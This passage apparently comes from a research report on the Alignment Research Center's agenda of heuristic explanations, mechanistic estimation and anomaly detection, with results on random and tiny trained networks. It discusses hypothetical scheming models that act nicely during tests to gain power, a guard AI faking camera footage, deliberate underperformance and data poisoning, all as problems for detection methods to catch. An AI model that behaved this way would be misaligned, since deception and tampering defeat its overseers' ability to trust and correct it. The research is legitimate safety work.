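The explanation π can be empty for a random network, but for a trained one it describes the learned structure. For a network with a trillion parameters, ARC hopes for a single explanation of roughly a trillion parameters. With that explanation, Gₘ should answer typical questions about the trained network as well as it answers questions about random networks with no explanation. A very specific question that takes n bits to pick out may need another n bits of advice. Increasing m accounts for the unstructured details that π leaves out.

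*Competing with sampling* illustrates how this division would work with a circuit that takes 100 input bits but whose output depends only on the first ten. The circuit outputs 1 on 49% of the 1,024 possible settings of those ten bits. The explanation should include the fact that only ten bits matter, but not the 49%, because that number is due to chance. The estimator finds the 49% by trying all 1,024 settings. If it only has time for 512, it counts each untried setting as one half, and its typical error is about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for a random sample of 512 inputs. With 1,024 runs the estimator is exactly right, while a random sample of that size would typically be off by about 1.6 points.

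The proposal answers much of Matolcsi's objection. Nobody has to decide which behaviors to explain, because π is supposed to cover everything the network has learned. That would include a scheme that training had built into the weights, even if it had never affected the model's performance.

But the proposal assumes that the learned structure fits into about as many parameters as the network has, that an algorithm can recognize it during training, and that an estimator can then use it. Christiano acknowledged that the new plan looks "a lot more ambitious" than the old one. He also accepted that the problem of allocating capacity returns when developers decide which facts about the outside world to model, such as those about the apples and the Moon. He proposes learning whatever facts are needed to predict the model's training error, which he thinks would cover at least everything the model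 could have learned about the world, though he did not say how much more.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, a 2026 post about simple layered networks, describes a method for random networks that treats the activity of each layer as normally distributed and then tracks the simplest departures from that. In a trained network, particular relationships among three or more neurons can matter much more. A layer of 256 neurons has 65,536 incoming weights but about 2.8 million groups of three neurons. An explanation no larger than the weights cannot list a separate number for every group, so it has to pick out the groups that matter and update that selection after each training step. ARC compares its work to a proof by induction, with random networks as the base case and this update as the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

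The closest result so far is for two-layer networks with a very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer is trained. In 2025 ARC reported that the advice its method needs would fit within the size limit for a certain range of accuracies. ARC believed that an algorithm could learn this advice in parallel with training, but had not finished the estimator that would use the advice.

### Short programs and long computations

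Even a very short explanation can be useless if it takes too long to use. Mike Winer of ARC illustrates this in Mike's-Eye View with the example of AlphaZero, a DeepMind system that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It used no records of human games, so a short program containing the rules and the learning method, together with a random seed, determines all its weights. The program and seed completely describe the network, but using that description requires repeating the whole training run.

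At the opposite extreme, the weights are long and ready to use, but they don't show why the network plays as it does. Winer suggests that the right advice might be a series of programs, starting with the short, slow one, in which each program is longer and faster than the last.

ARC has a related proposal based on compression. It calls a program efficiently compressible if a significantly shorter program can reconstruct it in time proportional to its length. AlphaZero's training program would not count, because it takes far too long to reconstruct the weights. ARC would first look for an estimator that works on any weights that cannot be compressed efficiently, because these should behave much like random ones. It would then replace a trained network with its shortest efficient compression, and the same estimator would work on that.

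Neyman wrote that it was unclear whether an algorithm could find the compression in parallel with training. ARC has since said that the idea doesn't quite work as stated. A network might begin by applying a one-way function (one that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse) to its weights. The structure that matters could then be in the function's output, while the weights look random and do not compress. Winer writes that good toy examples would be a huge win for this part of the agenda, and that continued failure to find them would be a "huge red flag".

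### Why ARC wants to watch training

The finished weights as a whole could pose a similar difficulty, because they might be as unreadable as a scrambled program. Cryptographers call this kind of scrambling indistinguishability obfuscation. If two programs have the same length and give the same output for every input, nobody with realistic computing power could tell which one a scrambled version came from. Ordinary training may never scramble a network this thoroughly, but ARC wants a method that would work even if it did.

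Watching a model's training can make its explanation easier to find. Suppose a training process picks two large primes and stores only their product in the network. Nobody knows how to recover the primes from a 2,048-bit product in a reasonable time with an ordinary computer, but someone who had watched the training could write them down. ARC's explaining process has the same advantage, because it has access to everything the training process does.

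Winer hopes that whenever the model learns a fact, the explanation will gain it too. If the model learned that a chemical makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer, the estimated risk of catastrophe would reflect this even if no human knew it. The same should hold for rules of thumb, such as which moves to consider in a certain kind of Go position. Winer thinks that extracting all of this from a finished model would be completely infeasible, but that doing so during training is likely to be possible. He accepts that this is loosely like training a second model that is known to be honest.

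The primes example makes the task look easier than it is, because the training process in that example handles the primes explicitly. Gradient descent changes huge numbers of weights slightly at every step, and no change is labeled as a new fact about refrigerators. An observer with the full record of training still has to find the structure in it.

Matolcsi objects that an AI company may tell ARC it no longer trains models from scratch and is only adding further training to a base model from 2024. ARC could not have watched the original training. As he understood ARC's position, this could be fatal to the plan, and ARC might have to ask the company to train a new model. A company that had kept its code, data and random seeds could in principle repeat the old run, but it would also have to pay for that run again. The plan could then cost much more than twice as much as the latest round of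 training.

Explaining the model from the start of training would create another difficulty. Early training mostly teaches a model to predict the next word, and Matolcsi thinks most of the computation probably still goes into this stage. ARC would have to explain why the model predicts text well, in enough detail that the explanation could later be turned into one for any particular behavior, such as why a diamond appears to be safe. He accepts that this is possible in theory, since limited further training also turns the model's general abilities into specific ones, but he finds the prospect daunting.

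### Less than even odds

Christiano made the optimistic case in *Returning to ARC* (2026). Mathematicians have found thousands of interesting phenomena and reliably explained them, all by hand. Gradient descent now finds much more complicated phenomena, so perhaps it could explain them too, if researchers knew how to set up the search. He calls this a bold hypothesis about how the difficulty of explaining something grows compared with the difficulty of finding it, and he gives it less than even odds.

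He applies the same idea to chess. For a program that learned to play by gradient descent, ARC would use gradient descent to learn the explanation. For a handwritten program, people would have to write the explanation too, which he conjectures would not be much harder than designing the program. Either explanation should make it possible to predict how often the program wins from a given position, using less computation than playing the games.

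The historical comparison is weaker than it looks. Mathematicians could spend decades on a problem and were free to leave it unsolved. ARC's method would have to keep up with a training run, at least on the parts that matter for safety.

One commenter wrote that the agenda sounded like a bet on P = NP and would fail. P = NP would mean that whenever a computer can check a solution quickly, it can also find one quickly, and most computer scientists believe this is false. The comparison is understandable because ARC described finding explanations as a search with an easily computed score. If P = NP were true, such a search would be easy whenever a short, checkable explanation existed.

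Christiano replied that the bet might well fail but "isn't really related to P=NP". ARC claims only that it could explain a network if it watched the training process that found it and used a comparable amount of computation, not that it could explain any network somebody handed it. That claim could be true even if P ≠ NP, as the example of the two primes shows. The commenter's comparison would be closer if ARC had only the finished weights, as it might with an old base model.

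ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks it has tried, including AlgZoo, its own collection of tiny test models. Christiano says ARC expects to handle larger networks by using more computation, without accepting a rougher account of what they have learned. He is prepared to give up on any method whose computational needs grow faster than those of training.

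## What about facts a model simply learned from data?

Christiano's confidence that explanations exist comes from systems that run entirely on known rules, such as simulated billiard balls. A model trained on real text also does things for reasons that lie outside it. Given the word "Barack", GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, continues with "Obama". The two words go together because Barack Obama won the US presidency in 2008, and one could explain his victory by the economic and political conditions of the time, and so on back to the Big Bang. But GPT-2 contains only the pairing, which it learned because the words often appear together in its training data. An explanation of GPT-2 therefore has to accept the pairing as a brute fact, or, in ARC's term, an empirical regularity.

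Matolcsi called this his biggest fear about finding heuristic explanations. At ARC, he noticed that the team often postponed its hardest questions until it had dealt with empirical regularities, and that it was making no progress on those either. He came to think the project would probably fail on this problem.

### Where an explanation may stop

An explanation that includes too many brute facts is useless for alignment. Suppose testers find that a model behaves nicely whenever a prompt asks it to, and someone records this as a regularity in the data that needs no further explanation. The estimator would then predict nice behavior after release because the model behaved nicely in testing, so a scheming model would look safe. ARC set out to avoid this kind of inference.

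A 2022 example from the Alignment Research Center shows the same danger. A model often predicts that a smiling face will appear on camera. ARC imagined that a single neuron in the model represents whether a person is standing there. An explanation that includes this neuron distinguishes a real person from a doctored picture, because the neuron is on for the person and off for the picture. An explanation that accepts "faces often appear on camera" as a brute fact treats both cases alike. ARC did not expect a real model to have one neuron for this, but thought the point would hold however the model represented people.

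It is hard to write a rule that accepts "Obama follows Barack" and rejects "the model behaves nicely when asked". Both are patterns the model learned in training, and both can be stated in one short sentence. A rule that accepts only facts with no deeper cause would wrongly reject facts, such as the Moon's orbit, that models learn without learning their causes.

The value of a chess queen is an awkward case in between. Players commonly count a queen as worth nine pawns. In principle this follows from the rules, but people learned it from experience, and in 2025 ARC expected to treat some facts of this kind as regularities. Christiano later called that idea "scary". He asked why, if the value of a queen can be a brute fact, "the model tells the truth" could not be one too.

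Matolcsi thought ARC needed a formal language that treats "Obama follows Barack" like an axiom but makes it easy to break "the model behaves nicely in testing" into smaller claims. For a scheming model, those claims would be that it wants power and that acting nicely during tests helps it get power. The search for explanations would then improve its score by finding the scheme. He knew of no good plan for building such a language.

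The defender who wanted the explanation search to copy gradient descent thought this would also settle which facts count as basic. On this view, deception is intentional, so a deceptive model's good behavior comes from reasoning inside the network, and neither training nor the search would treat that behavior as basic. Matolcsi's doubts about building such a score apply here too.

### Calculators, the internet and other agents

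Some behavior depends on things outside the network. Suppose a model answers arithmetic questions by writing an expression and running it in a Python interpreter. If the model writes the right expression 90% of the time and the interpreter never errs, the model is right 90% of the time. Its weights might explain why it writes the right expression, but they can't explain why the interpreter works. Similarly, explaining the behavior of a model that uses Google requires facts about the internet, and explaining the behavior of one that talks to people requires facts about human nature.

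In 2025 ARC answered that the explanation should contain as much about these facts as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to reconcile this with ARC's other requirement, that the explanation account for the model's real accuracy. An explanation limited to what the model has learned seems to show only why the model would expect to be right. If somebody broke the interpreter, the expected accuracy would stay at 90% while the real accuracy fell. He also thought it was unclear whether a model has any beliefs about why it succeeds.

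Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC wants to explain the accuracy itself. The explanation can include facts about the environment, such as the fact that typing an expression into a calculator gives an accurate result. ARC would learn these facts with the same flexible representations that machine learning uses and judge them by how well they predict intermediate quantities. A broken interpreter would make one of the learned facts false, and the estimate would be wrong until somebody corrected it.

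Other agents are harder to deal with than calculators. Matolcsi explains why a store will have food tomorrow by saying that it has fairly competent employees whose job is to stack the shelves, without knowing where they buy the food or how they transport it. He sees no other concise way to explain events in a world full of agents, so he expects a formal explanation of why the diamond stays on camera to contain steps like this.

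But if the whole explanation is that a very competent guard AI wants the cameras to show a diamond, it applies equally to a guard that protects the diamond and one that fakes the footage. The problem comes back if an honest guard designs another AI or hires people, because someone then has to explain why the helpers' work keeps the diamond on camera. Matolcsi never learned how much of an explanation could appeal to goals in this way.

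Christiano has answered part of this. In the discussion under *Returning to ARC*, he said that the word "trying" would never appear in the output of ARC's system. If a chess program deliberately plays badly in some positions, the estimator should give it a lower chance of winning there, because the explanation has to include whatever mechanism makes it lose. ARC can avoid appealing to the model's goals because it can inspect the model's internals. It can't inspect a shopkeeper's brain in the same way, so it would have to learn facts about people from data. Some of those facts may amount to "the staff usually do their jobs".

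Christiano agreed that people would be uncertain whether an AI built by the guard was aligned, and added that the guard would be uncertain too. ARC hopes to offer AI systems that do AI research the same techniques it offers human researchers, but it does not promise that an aligned AI will succeed in aligning the systems it builds.

### A more limited goal

When Matolcsi published his criticisms in 2025, Hilton replied that the best case for ARC's work did not depend on the full plan. His goal was a formal framework for heuristic arguments, developed enough for ARC to apply it convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a framework would very likely be useful for something, as would a complete account of networks from interpretability research. On this view, mechanistic anomaly detection and low probability estimation were proofs of concept that ARC might revise.

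Matolcsi agreed that this would be exciting, but he did not think it avoided the problem of learned facts. Networks trained on purely algorithmic tasks, such as finding the second-largest number in a list, avoid it. The network and the correct procedure are both algorithms, so the claim that they agree on 85% of a formally defined set of inputs is a mathematical statement. But he was not very interested in explaining such networks one at a time, and he suspected that a single method for many of them would already need something like a solution to empirical regularities. He asked Hilton for a goal that would not need such a solution but would still have many uses.

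After discussing it with others, Hilton conceded that no realistic alignment application can avoid the question, because any model that might pose an alignment problem will have learned from real data. He could offer only one possible exception, low probability estimation with a formally defined set of inputs and a formally defined catastrophe, and he did not find it compelling for three reasons. The model would still have trained on real data, so ARC would have to explain what matters for the formal question without explaining everything else the model had learned. Empirical regularities might matter even for the formal question. Finally, considering only formal questions would make the results less useful.

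Hilton still thought that the problem of empirical regularities was no harder than the rest of the agenda and would become much more concrete once ARC had a working notion of explanation. He therefore preferred to solve the explanation problem first, though he now thought it was worth doing some work on both problems at once.

Participants also discussed a way to make realistic inputs formal. Developers could train a generator, a network that turns random numbers into realistic inputs. Because the generator is a fixed computation, how often a catastrophe detector would flag the model's responses to the generated inputs is a purely mathematical question. One participant argued that this would require few extra resources. Developers need to train something like a generator anyway, and if explaining a network takes few resources beyond those used to train it, the same should be true of the generator.

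The objection was that this "just passes the buck", because the generator would produce "Obama" after "Barack" for the same reason GPT-2 does, and ARC would have to explain the generator's behavior too. Something eventually has to learn from real data, and the participant who had defended the cost agreed that the original problem returns at that point.

### Separating the weights from the world

ARC's position has since changed. Christiano wrote in 2026 that ARC now intends to explain everything in a purely computational system and to accept unexplained regularities only when the inputs come from an unknown source. The value of a queen now needs an explanation, because chess has exact rules and a particular opponent program is also a known computation. ARC should be able to predict from a model's weights how much less likely the model is to win after losing its queen, with 96.2% as an illustrative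 figure. Christiano wants this prediction to be more accurate than an estimate from playing a batch of games.

The change makes the agenda easier to refute, because ARC could not blame a failure to explain a chess program on empirical regularities.

For real data, ARC plans to learn facts about the data, take them as given, and derive the network's behavior from them. It wants these facts to be as simple as possible, and Christiano thinks this preference removes the need for a strict line between facts that can be taken as given and those that can't. A model needs only a tiny set of parameters to represent "Obama follows Barack". But "model M always behaves nicely when asked", as a fact about the data, is about as complicated as M itself. It would mean that inputs are drawn at random and then discarded if M misbehaves on them, which no sensible learning system would infer. ARC wants to derive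 the model's performance from a giant collection of small facts that correspond very roughly to a subset of the model's parameters.

Some learned facts have no explanation shorter than the facts themselves. If a network memorizes a random bit for each string of 20 bits, no explanation of why its answers are right is shorter than the full list, which is about a million bits long. But Christiano expects the behavior of a model capable of misalignment to come from internal machinery. If he is right, ARC can try to derive what that machinery does.

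This is a good reply to Matolcsi's main example. Helpful answers may well follow polite requests in the training data, and ARC can accept that as a simple fact about the data. But whether M will give helpful answers to new requests depends on M's weights, so ARC would have to work that out from the weights.

The separation is less secure when somebody has shaped the data, because the Alignment Research Center (ARC) trusts samples only from a world that nobody has trained to look good. ARC's Mike Winer makes an exception for data poisoning, in which an attacker plants misleading examples in the training data. Text written by other AI systems might raise a similar worry, since training has shaped those systems too.

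In the *Returning to ARC* discussion, Christiano also accepts that the learned facts must generalize to situations outside the data. ARC would therefore still rely on ordinary machine learning to describe the world, but not to predict how the model behaves in it.

### A Gaussian with an unknown mean

The simplest version of the plan appears in the Mike's-Eye View. The inputs are single numbers drawn from a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve, whose spread is known but whose mean is not. Given T samples, the task is to estimate the average output of a function f, which stands in for the network. One could run all T samples through f and average the results. ARC would instead use the samples only to estimate the mean, and then compute the average of f over that bell curve mechanistically. When T is large, the expected squared errors are:

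Running the samples through f: Var(f) / T

Estimating the mean first: about ρ² × Var(f) / T

Var(f) is the variance of f's output, and ρ is the correlation between f(x) and x. Winer states that both errors shrink in proportion to 1/T and that ARC's method has the better constant. The factor ρ² arises because an error of d in the estimated mean, when d is small, shifts the computed average by about d × Cov(f, x)/σ², where σ² is the variance of x and Cov(f, x) is the covariance of f(x) and x. The expected value of d² is σ²/T, so the expected squared error is Cov(f, x)²/(σ²T), which equals ρ² × Var(f)/T. Since ρ² is at most 1, estimating the mean first is at least as accurate for large T. The two methods are equally accurate if f is a straight line.

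The advantage can be very large for rare events. Suppose the true mean is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and f equals 1 when x is above 4 and 0 otherwise. About one input in 31,600 is above 4. Averaging f over 1,000 samples gives an estimate of exactly zero about 97% of the time, and otherwise an estimate of at least 0.001, which is more than 30 times too high. Estimating the mean first and calculating the probability from it typically gives an answer within about 13% of the true value.

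That accuracy depends on the assumption that the inputs follow a bell curve. If one input in 10,000 came from a much wider curve, with a standard deviation of 10, values above 4 would be about twice as common. Yet about nine in ten samples of 1,000 inputs would contain none from that curve. Winer acknowledges that the method probably needs some prior assumption about the form of the inputs, but he suggests that it could handle more complicated ones, such as that the inputs come from a generative network with random weights. Nobody has a formula for what people will type into a chatbot, so ARC's estimate of a rare catastrophe would depend on how well its learned description of the inputs covers unusual ones.

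ARC has barely begun to work on this problem, although the Mike's-Eye View describes some progress. Within a few months, ARC went from not knowing how to approach it to having a series of bounded technical questions, but these still require too much background to hand to outside researchers. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano lists separating "learning about the environment" from "testing computational machinery" among ARC's most ambitious goals.

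Christiano says ARC could test the idea fairly quickly once it can explain networks in purely computational settings, which it cannot yet do. He expects that if the agenda fails, it will probably fail in those settings too, so he is not worried about leaving real data until later. Matolcsi had seen this kind of postponement as avoiding the agenda's central question. He thanked Christiano for the update but said he was no longer close enough to the work to respond in detail.

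## What have the methods achieved on small networks?

ARC's firmest results are for networks with random weights and random inputs, where the problem of learned facts does not arise. ARC has succeeded with trained networks only when they were tiny.

The main test case is the multilayer perceptron (MLP), a network in which each layer multiplies its inputs by a matrix of weights and then applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each neuron separately. In ARC's setup, every layer has n neurons, and both the weights and the inputs are drawn at random from bell curves. The task is to estimate a particular network's average output over all inputs, given its weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this without running the network.

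### How cumulant propagation works

Their method, cumulant propagation, starts from the distribution of the inputs and approximates the distribution of the neurons' activity one layer at a time. It describes each distribution by its cumulants. First-order cumulants are the means, and second-order are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third order and above measure how far a distribution departs from a Gaussian, for which they are all zero.

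Multiplying by the weights causes no error. If the activity in a layer has mean μ and covariance Σ, multiplying it by the weight matrix W gives mean Wμ and covariance WΣWᵀ. Higher cumulants follow a similar rule.

The activation function is harder. Covariance propagation, the version that stops at second order, treats the numbers arriving at the neurons as jointly Gaussian. For ReLU it then updates three quantities:

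- Mean: the average of ReLU(z) over the neuron's bell curve.
- Variance: the average of ReLU(z)² over the same curve, minus the square of the mean.
- Covariance of two neurons: the old covariance, times the probability that the first neuron's input is positive, times the same probability for the second neuron.

Suppose two neurons receive Gaussian inputs with mean 0, variance 1 and covariance 0.1. Each output has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The covariance rule estimates the covariance of the outputs as 0.1 × ½ × ½ = 0.025, and the exact value is 0.0258.

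The covariance rule is the first term of a series whose later terms contain the square, the cube and higher powers of the old covariance. Between two different neurons, that covariance is typically about 1/√n, or 0.06 at width 256, so the later terms hardly matter. They matter a lot when a neuron is paired with itself, because the rule would then give a variance of 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25 instead of 0.341, and widening the network would not reduce that error. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate variances exactly and treat repeated neurons similarly at higher orders. When they removed this correction, along with another that keeps one summary number for the next order up, the error stopped shrinking with width and the method did worse than sampling. The basic idea dates from 2022, but ARC says it found these details only because it had set out to beat sampling.

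Covariance propagation still leaves some error because the real activity is not quite Gaussian. Tracking third-order and fourth-order cumulants removes more of it. If K is the highest order tracked, the expected squared error in a wide network of width n shrinks like 1/nᴷ, so doubling the width cuts it fourfold at K = 2 and eightfold at K = 3. A direct implementation takes about nᴷ⁺¹ operations per layer, so higher orders need more computation. From third order up, a factorized version stores the highest cumulants in a compact form and reduces the number of operations by a factor of about n.

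To reach an expected squared error of about ε², the two approaches need roughly:

Sampling: n²/ε² operations

Factorized cumulant propagation: n/ε² operations

Wu and colleagues proved this for random networks of any fixed depth, on average over the weights. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which ReLU is not, though they believe it would extend to other functions with more work. It also requires a fairly demanding error target, with ε² no larger than about 1/n². Both figures leave out constant factors, and the constant for cumulant propagation gets worse with depth. The theorem therefore guarantees that cumulant propagation is the better method at some large enough width, but doesn't guarantee this at any width people use.

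### Tests at width 256

Wu and colleagues tested their algorithms on ReLU networks of realistic size, with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. They took the average of 2³⁴ runs, about 17 billion, as the true answer for each network. At width 256 with 4 hidden layers, their best algorithms beat sampling across seven orders of magnitude in the amount of computation used, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling does, improved on ordinary sampling by a factor of only 1 to 10.

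The advantage shrinks as networks get deeper. At width 256, it was a factor of about 1,000 for 2 hidden layers and between 10 and 100 for 4. With 8 hidden layers, the algorithm began to do worse than sampling once it tracked fourth-order cumulants. Wu and colleagues conjecture that for a network with L hidden layers the squared error is at most a constant times (L/n)ᴷ, and their measurements roughly fit this. Going from 4 to 8 layers would then multiply the error by 4 at K = 2 and by 16 at K = 4, while the accuracy of sampling does not fall with depth. In narrow networks, tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse. ARC believes that some method without samples avoids this loss, but it has not found one.

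These comparisons count arithmetic operations, not running time. The algorithms often take longer than sampling to reach the same accuracy because ARC has not seriously tried to optimize its code for real hardware. Wu and colleagues expect more programming work to solve this.

The results on rare outputs are more relevant to safety. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a test of whether its input exceeds 3, so the average output became a small probability. They tried this on 205 random networks of width 256, giving sampling about as much computation as their own method, cumulant propagation. That was enough for 5,695 runs, and with that many runs sampling is worse than guessing zero when the true probability is below one in 5,695. Cumulant propagation had a relative error of under 30% for events 100 times rarer than that, about one in 570,000. It beat sampling and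 three other methods until the events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than one in 5,695.

This is good evidence that analyzing weights can measure the probability of events too rare to appear in samples. But the events here are rare only because they lie far out in the tail of a random network's distribution. Training can produce rare behavior in other ways, such as through a particular combination of inputs, and the method has no guarantees for those cases.

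Wu and colleagues also used their estimates for training. They trained a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 by lowering the estimated error instead of the error on samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training with similar computation. They suspect this is because the guarantees hold for random networks and not for partly trained ones.

ARC had also hoped to show that mechanistic methods could always do strictly better than sampling. Sampling's squared error with m runs falls like 1/m, so its total over ever larger budgets, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, grows without limit. An estimator whose errors, added up in roughly the same way, have a finite total must beat sampling by at least a logarithmic factor. Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported estimators that achieve this for several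 problems, including estimating the fraction of true-or-false assignments that satisfy a random logical formula. But in a collaboration between ARC and OpenAI, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general conjecture. The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which requires mechanistic methods only to do as well as sampling.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

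In May 2026, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened the problem to the public as the White-Box Estimation Challenge, run with AIcrowd, a company that hosts machine learning contests. "White-box" means using a network's weights, but contestants could use any method, including sampling. ARC wrote in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* that it strongly expected the best possible algorithms to avoid sampling entirely.

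Each entry is a program that receives the weights of a random ReLU network and estimates the average activity of every neuron. Only the last layer counts towards the ranking. According to AIcrowd, the score is the mean squared error multiplied by the fraction of the computing budget the program used, so lower is better. The fraction has a minimum so that inaccurate programs can't win by using very little compute.

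The warm-up round used networks with 8 hidden layers. AIcrowd's *Phase 1 of the White-Box Estimation Challenge is LIVE* (2026) raised the number to 32 and kept the width at 256. The budget was 2.72 × 10¹¹ operations per network, enough for about 65,000 ordinary runs. ARC's own method was likely to struggle at that depth, because the ratio of depth to width (L/n) was eight times as large as in the test with 4 hidden layers.

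Phase 1 closed on 31 July. AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live* (2026) reports that the best methods "tended to be based on variations of sampling". The organizers were still re-running Phase 1 entries privately when they posted it, so the published scores are provisional. Public scores can also be misleading. In *Phase 1 final evaluation question*, marius_binner pointed out an entry that used varying amounts of computation on the 50 public networks but exactly the same amount on every private one, which suggested that somebody had tuned it to the public set.

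Several of the best documented entries used spherical cubature. In a ReLU network without added constants, doubling the input doubles the output, so the average depends only on how the network responds to each direction. Contestants therefore ran the network on a fixed set of 66,048 evenly spread directions, called a Kerdock design, and averaged the results. skye_nygaard (2026), in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation*, called the design "network-independent" because the same directions work for any weights. The method is a very good way to choose samples, but it does not analyze the network.

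The fullest comparison comes from a contestant. jamesrahenry (2026), in *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, summarized the write-ups with help from a language model, and the organizers have not endorsed the result. These are some of the public figures, in units of 10⁻⁷:

| Entry | Method | Squared error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | Random inputs, full budget | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| skye_nygaard | Cubature | 2.4 | 1.6 |
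| Team Puffi | Cubature, corrected with cumulants | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Team Puffi | Cumulants only | 26.6 | 16.5 |
| keenanpepper | Learned formulas only | 150 | 19.5 |
| ednacob | Unpublished | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The entries that avoided sampling scored worse than plain sampling, and Team Puffi's cubature entry scored about 18 times better than its own cumulant entry. The cubature entry ran the network on the fixed directions, used cumulants to estimate the sampling error at the ninth layer, and passed a correction on to the last layer. The correction lowered the final error by about 18%. Other entries inspected the network for neurons that never fire and skipped them. Analyzing the network helped these entries, but they got most of their accuracy from running it on tens of thousands of inputs.

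The organizers removed two entries that had scored far better than any of the others. No outsider can say how the highest-scoring remaining entry, by ednacob, works. Another contestant, trim_qewas, tested how far formulas based on means and covariances could go by supplying the exact means and covariances at every layer. The resulting estimate would still have placed only about fifth on the leaderboard at the time.

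The scoring rule partly explains the result. According to the census, Phase 1 counted every program as using at least a tenth of the budget, or about 6,500 runs, while a simple cumulant method uses about as much compute as 512 runs at this width. In *predicting a network without running*, jamesrahenry compared a formula-based method with plain sampling at equal compute and found them nearly tied at width 256 and depth 32. The depth at which sampling overtakes the formulas rose from under 24 layers at width 64 to at least 48 at width 1,024. So the formulas do well when compute is scarce but fall behind when a sampler can do many more runs.

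The contest does not refute ARC's prediction, which was about the best possible algorithm, not the best one people could find in six weeks. But the matching sampling principle is supposed to hold for any architecture, and at this shape and budget no published entry matched sampling without using samples. Wu and colleagues conjecture that a mechanistic method can match any estimation procedure. If so, one must exist that does as well as cubature with the Kerdock design, which is a harder target than sampling.

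Phase 2 used networks 1,024 neurons wide and 16 layers deep, which the organizers chose to make cumulant methods more competitive. The compute budget again allows about 65,000 plain runs. The ratio of depth to width, L/n, is eight times smaller than in Phase 1, so if the conjectured formula is right, the error of cumulant propagation should fall by a factor of 64 at K = 2 and 512 at K = 3. A win for mechanistic methods would therefore support ARC's results on wide networks but would not settle the problem of depth. AIcrowd set the entry deadline for 17 October 2026, and a contestant on its forum said winners would be announced on 15 November.

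ARC also offers separate prizes of $10,000 and $20,000 for the best algorithmic ideas in the two phases. *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* (Alignment Research Center, 2026) states that ARC is most interested in mechanistic methods and less interested in entries that rely heavily on sampling. The awards will therefore provide little evidence about which approach is more accurate.

### Trained networks with 10, 32 and 432 parameters

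Training creates structure in a network that the methods for random weights are not designed to find. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has studied this structure in very small networks and published a collection of them, *AlgZoo*. The models have between 8 and 1,408 parameters, and each has learned a simple algorithmic task. ARC has spent the most time on networks that read a list of numbers one at a time and output the position of the second-largest.

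Explaining such a network, in ARC's sense, means estimating its accuracy mechanistically. If the network chooses among ten positions, someone who hasn't analyzed it at all might estimate 10%, which counts as a mechanistic estimate but a very poor one.

Surprise accounting is a stricter test than matching sampling. It adds up, in bits, how unlikely the facts used in an explanation were and how surprising the network's accuracy remains given the explanation. ARC considers a network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimization used to select the network.

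The smallest of ARC's three worked examples has 10 parameters and has to find the smaller of two numbers. Its answer depends on the difference between two output scores, which ARC showed has six linear pieces, each of the form a₀x₀ − a₁x₁ with both coefficients positive. In four of the pieces, the sign of the difference always gives the right answer. In the other two, the coefficients are equal to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network makes a mistake only when the two numbers are extremely close. This gives an error rate of one in 2π × 2¹¹, or about one in 13,000, which is very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of runs to do as well.

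The surprise totals about 40 bits, with 14 from checking the signs and rough sizes of the weights, 4 from comparing coefficients in the four pieces, and about 22 from the two near-equalities. ARC thinks this plausibly matches the amount of optimization in training, and considers the network fully understood. It also used the analysis to write down weights that give a perfect score.

This approach checks every piece, and the number of pieces grows exponentially with the length of the list. For a 32-parameter network that handles lists of three, ARC used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. The network is right 98.5% of the time, and ARC's method estimates that figure about as efficiently as sampling does. ARC says it "more-or-less" understands this network, the largest for which it makes that claim.

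The next network that ARC studied closely has 432 parameters, handles lists of ten and is right 95.3% of the time. Checking every piece is no longer practical, so ARC looked for meaning in the 16 hidden neurons and made sense of five. One of them approximately stores the largest number seen so far, excluding the latest. Others combine to give the largest number excluding one particular entry. ARC used this idea to build its own network with 22 hidden neurons, which is right 99% of the time.

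But understanding five neurons does not give an estimate of the trained network's accuracy. Most of the other eleven are densely connected to the rest, and ARC could not match them to the parts of its handmade network. The descriptions of the five are also approximate, with larger errors for more complex neurons. ARC thinks that a good estimate would have to combine such descriptions with the exhaustive checks that worked on the smaller networks, and that an algorithm would have to do most of this.

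Sampling, by contrast, works well on the 432-parameter network. One run takes about 3,000 multiplications, so 10,000 runs take about 30 million and typically give the accuracy to within 0.2 percentage points. ARC says that matching this performance with a mechanistic estimate would be a major research breakthrough, even without a full understanding of the network. It has set this as a public challenge, and asks for a method that works on average over copies of the network with slightly altered weights, because an estimate for a single network might be right by luck.

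## Would good explanations expose a deceptive model?

Even if ARC could explain everything that a network has learned, it would still have to turn the explanation into a warning that the network is deceptive. Mechanistic anomaly detection (MAD) would do this by detecting when a good-looking output has an unusual cause, and low probability estimation (LPE) by estimating how often the network would cause a catastrophe. Matolcsi examined each method in a separate post and was doubtful about both.

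### False alarms and missed alarms

In 2022 ARC proposed a way to turn "the usual reason" into a test. Developers collect training data in which the probability of tampering is below some small number ε. An algorithm then explains why the diamond usually appears safe, probably by combining many mechanisms. Any selection of these mechanisms that accounts for at least a share 1 − ε of the behavior might be the full list of honest ones, since everything it leaves out could be tampering. When the diamond appears safe in a new case, the algorithm raises an alarm if it finds a selection that accounts for that share of the training behavior but not for the new case.

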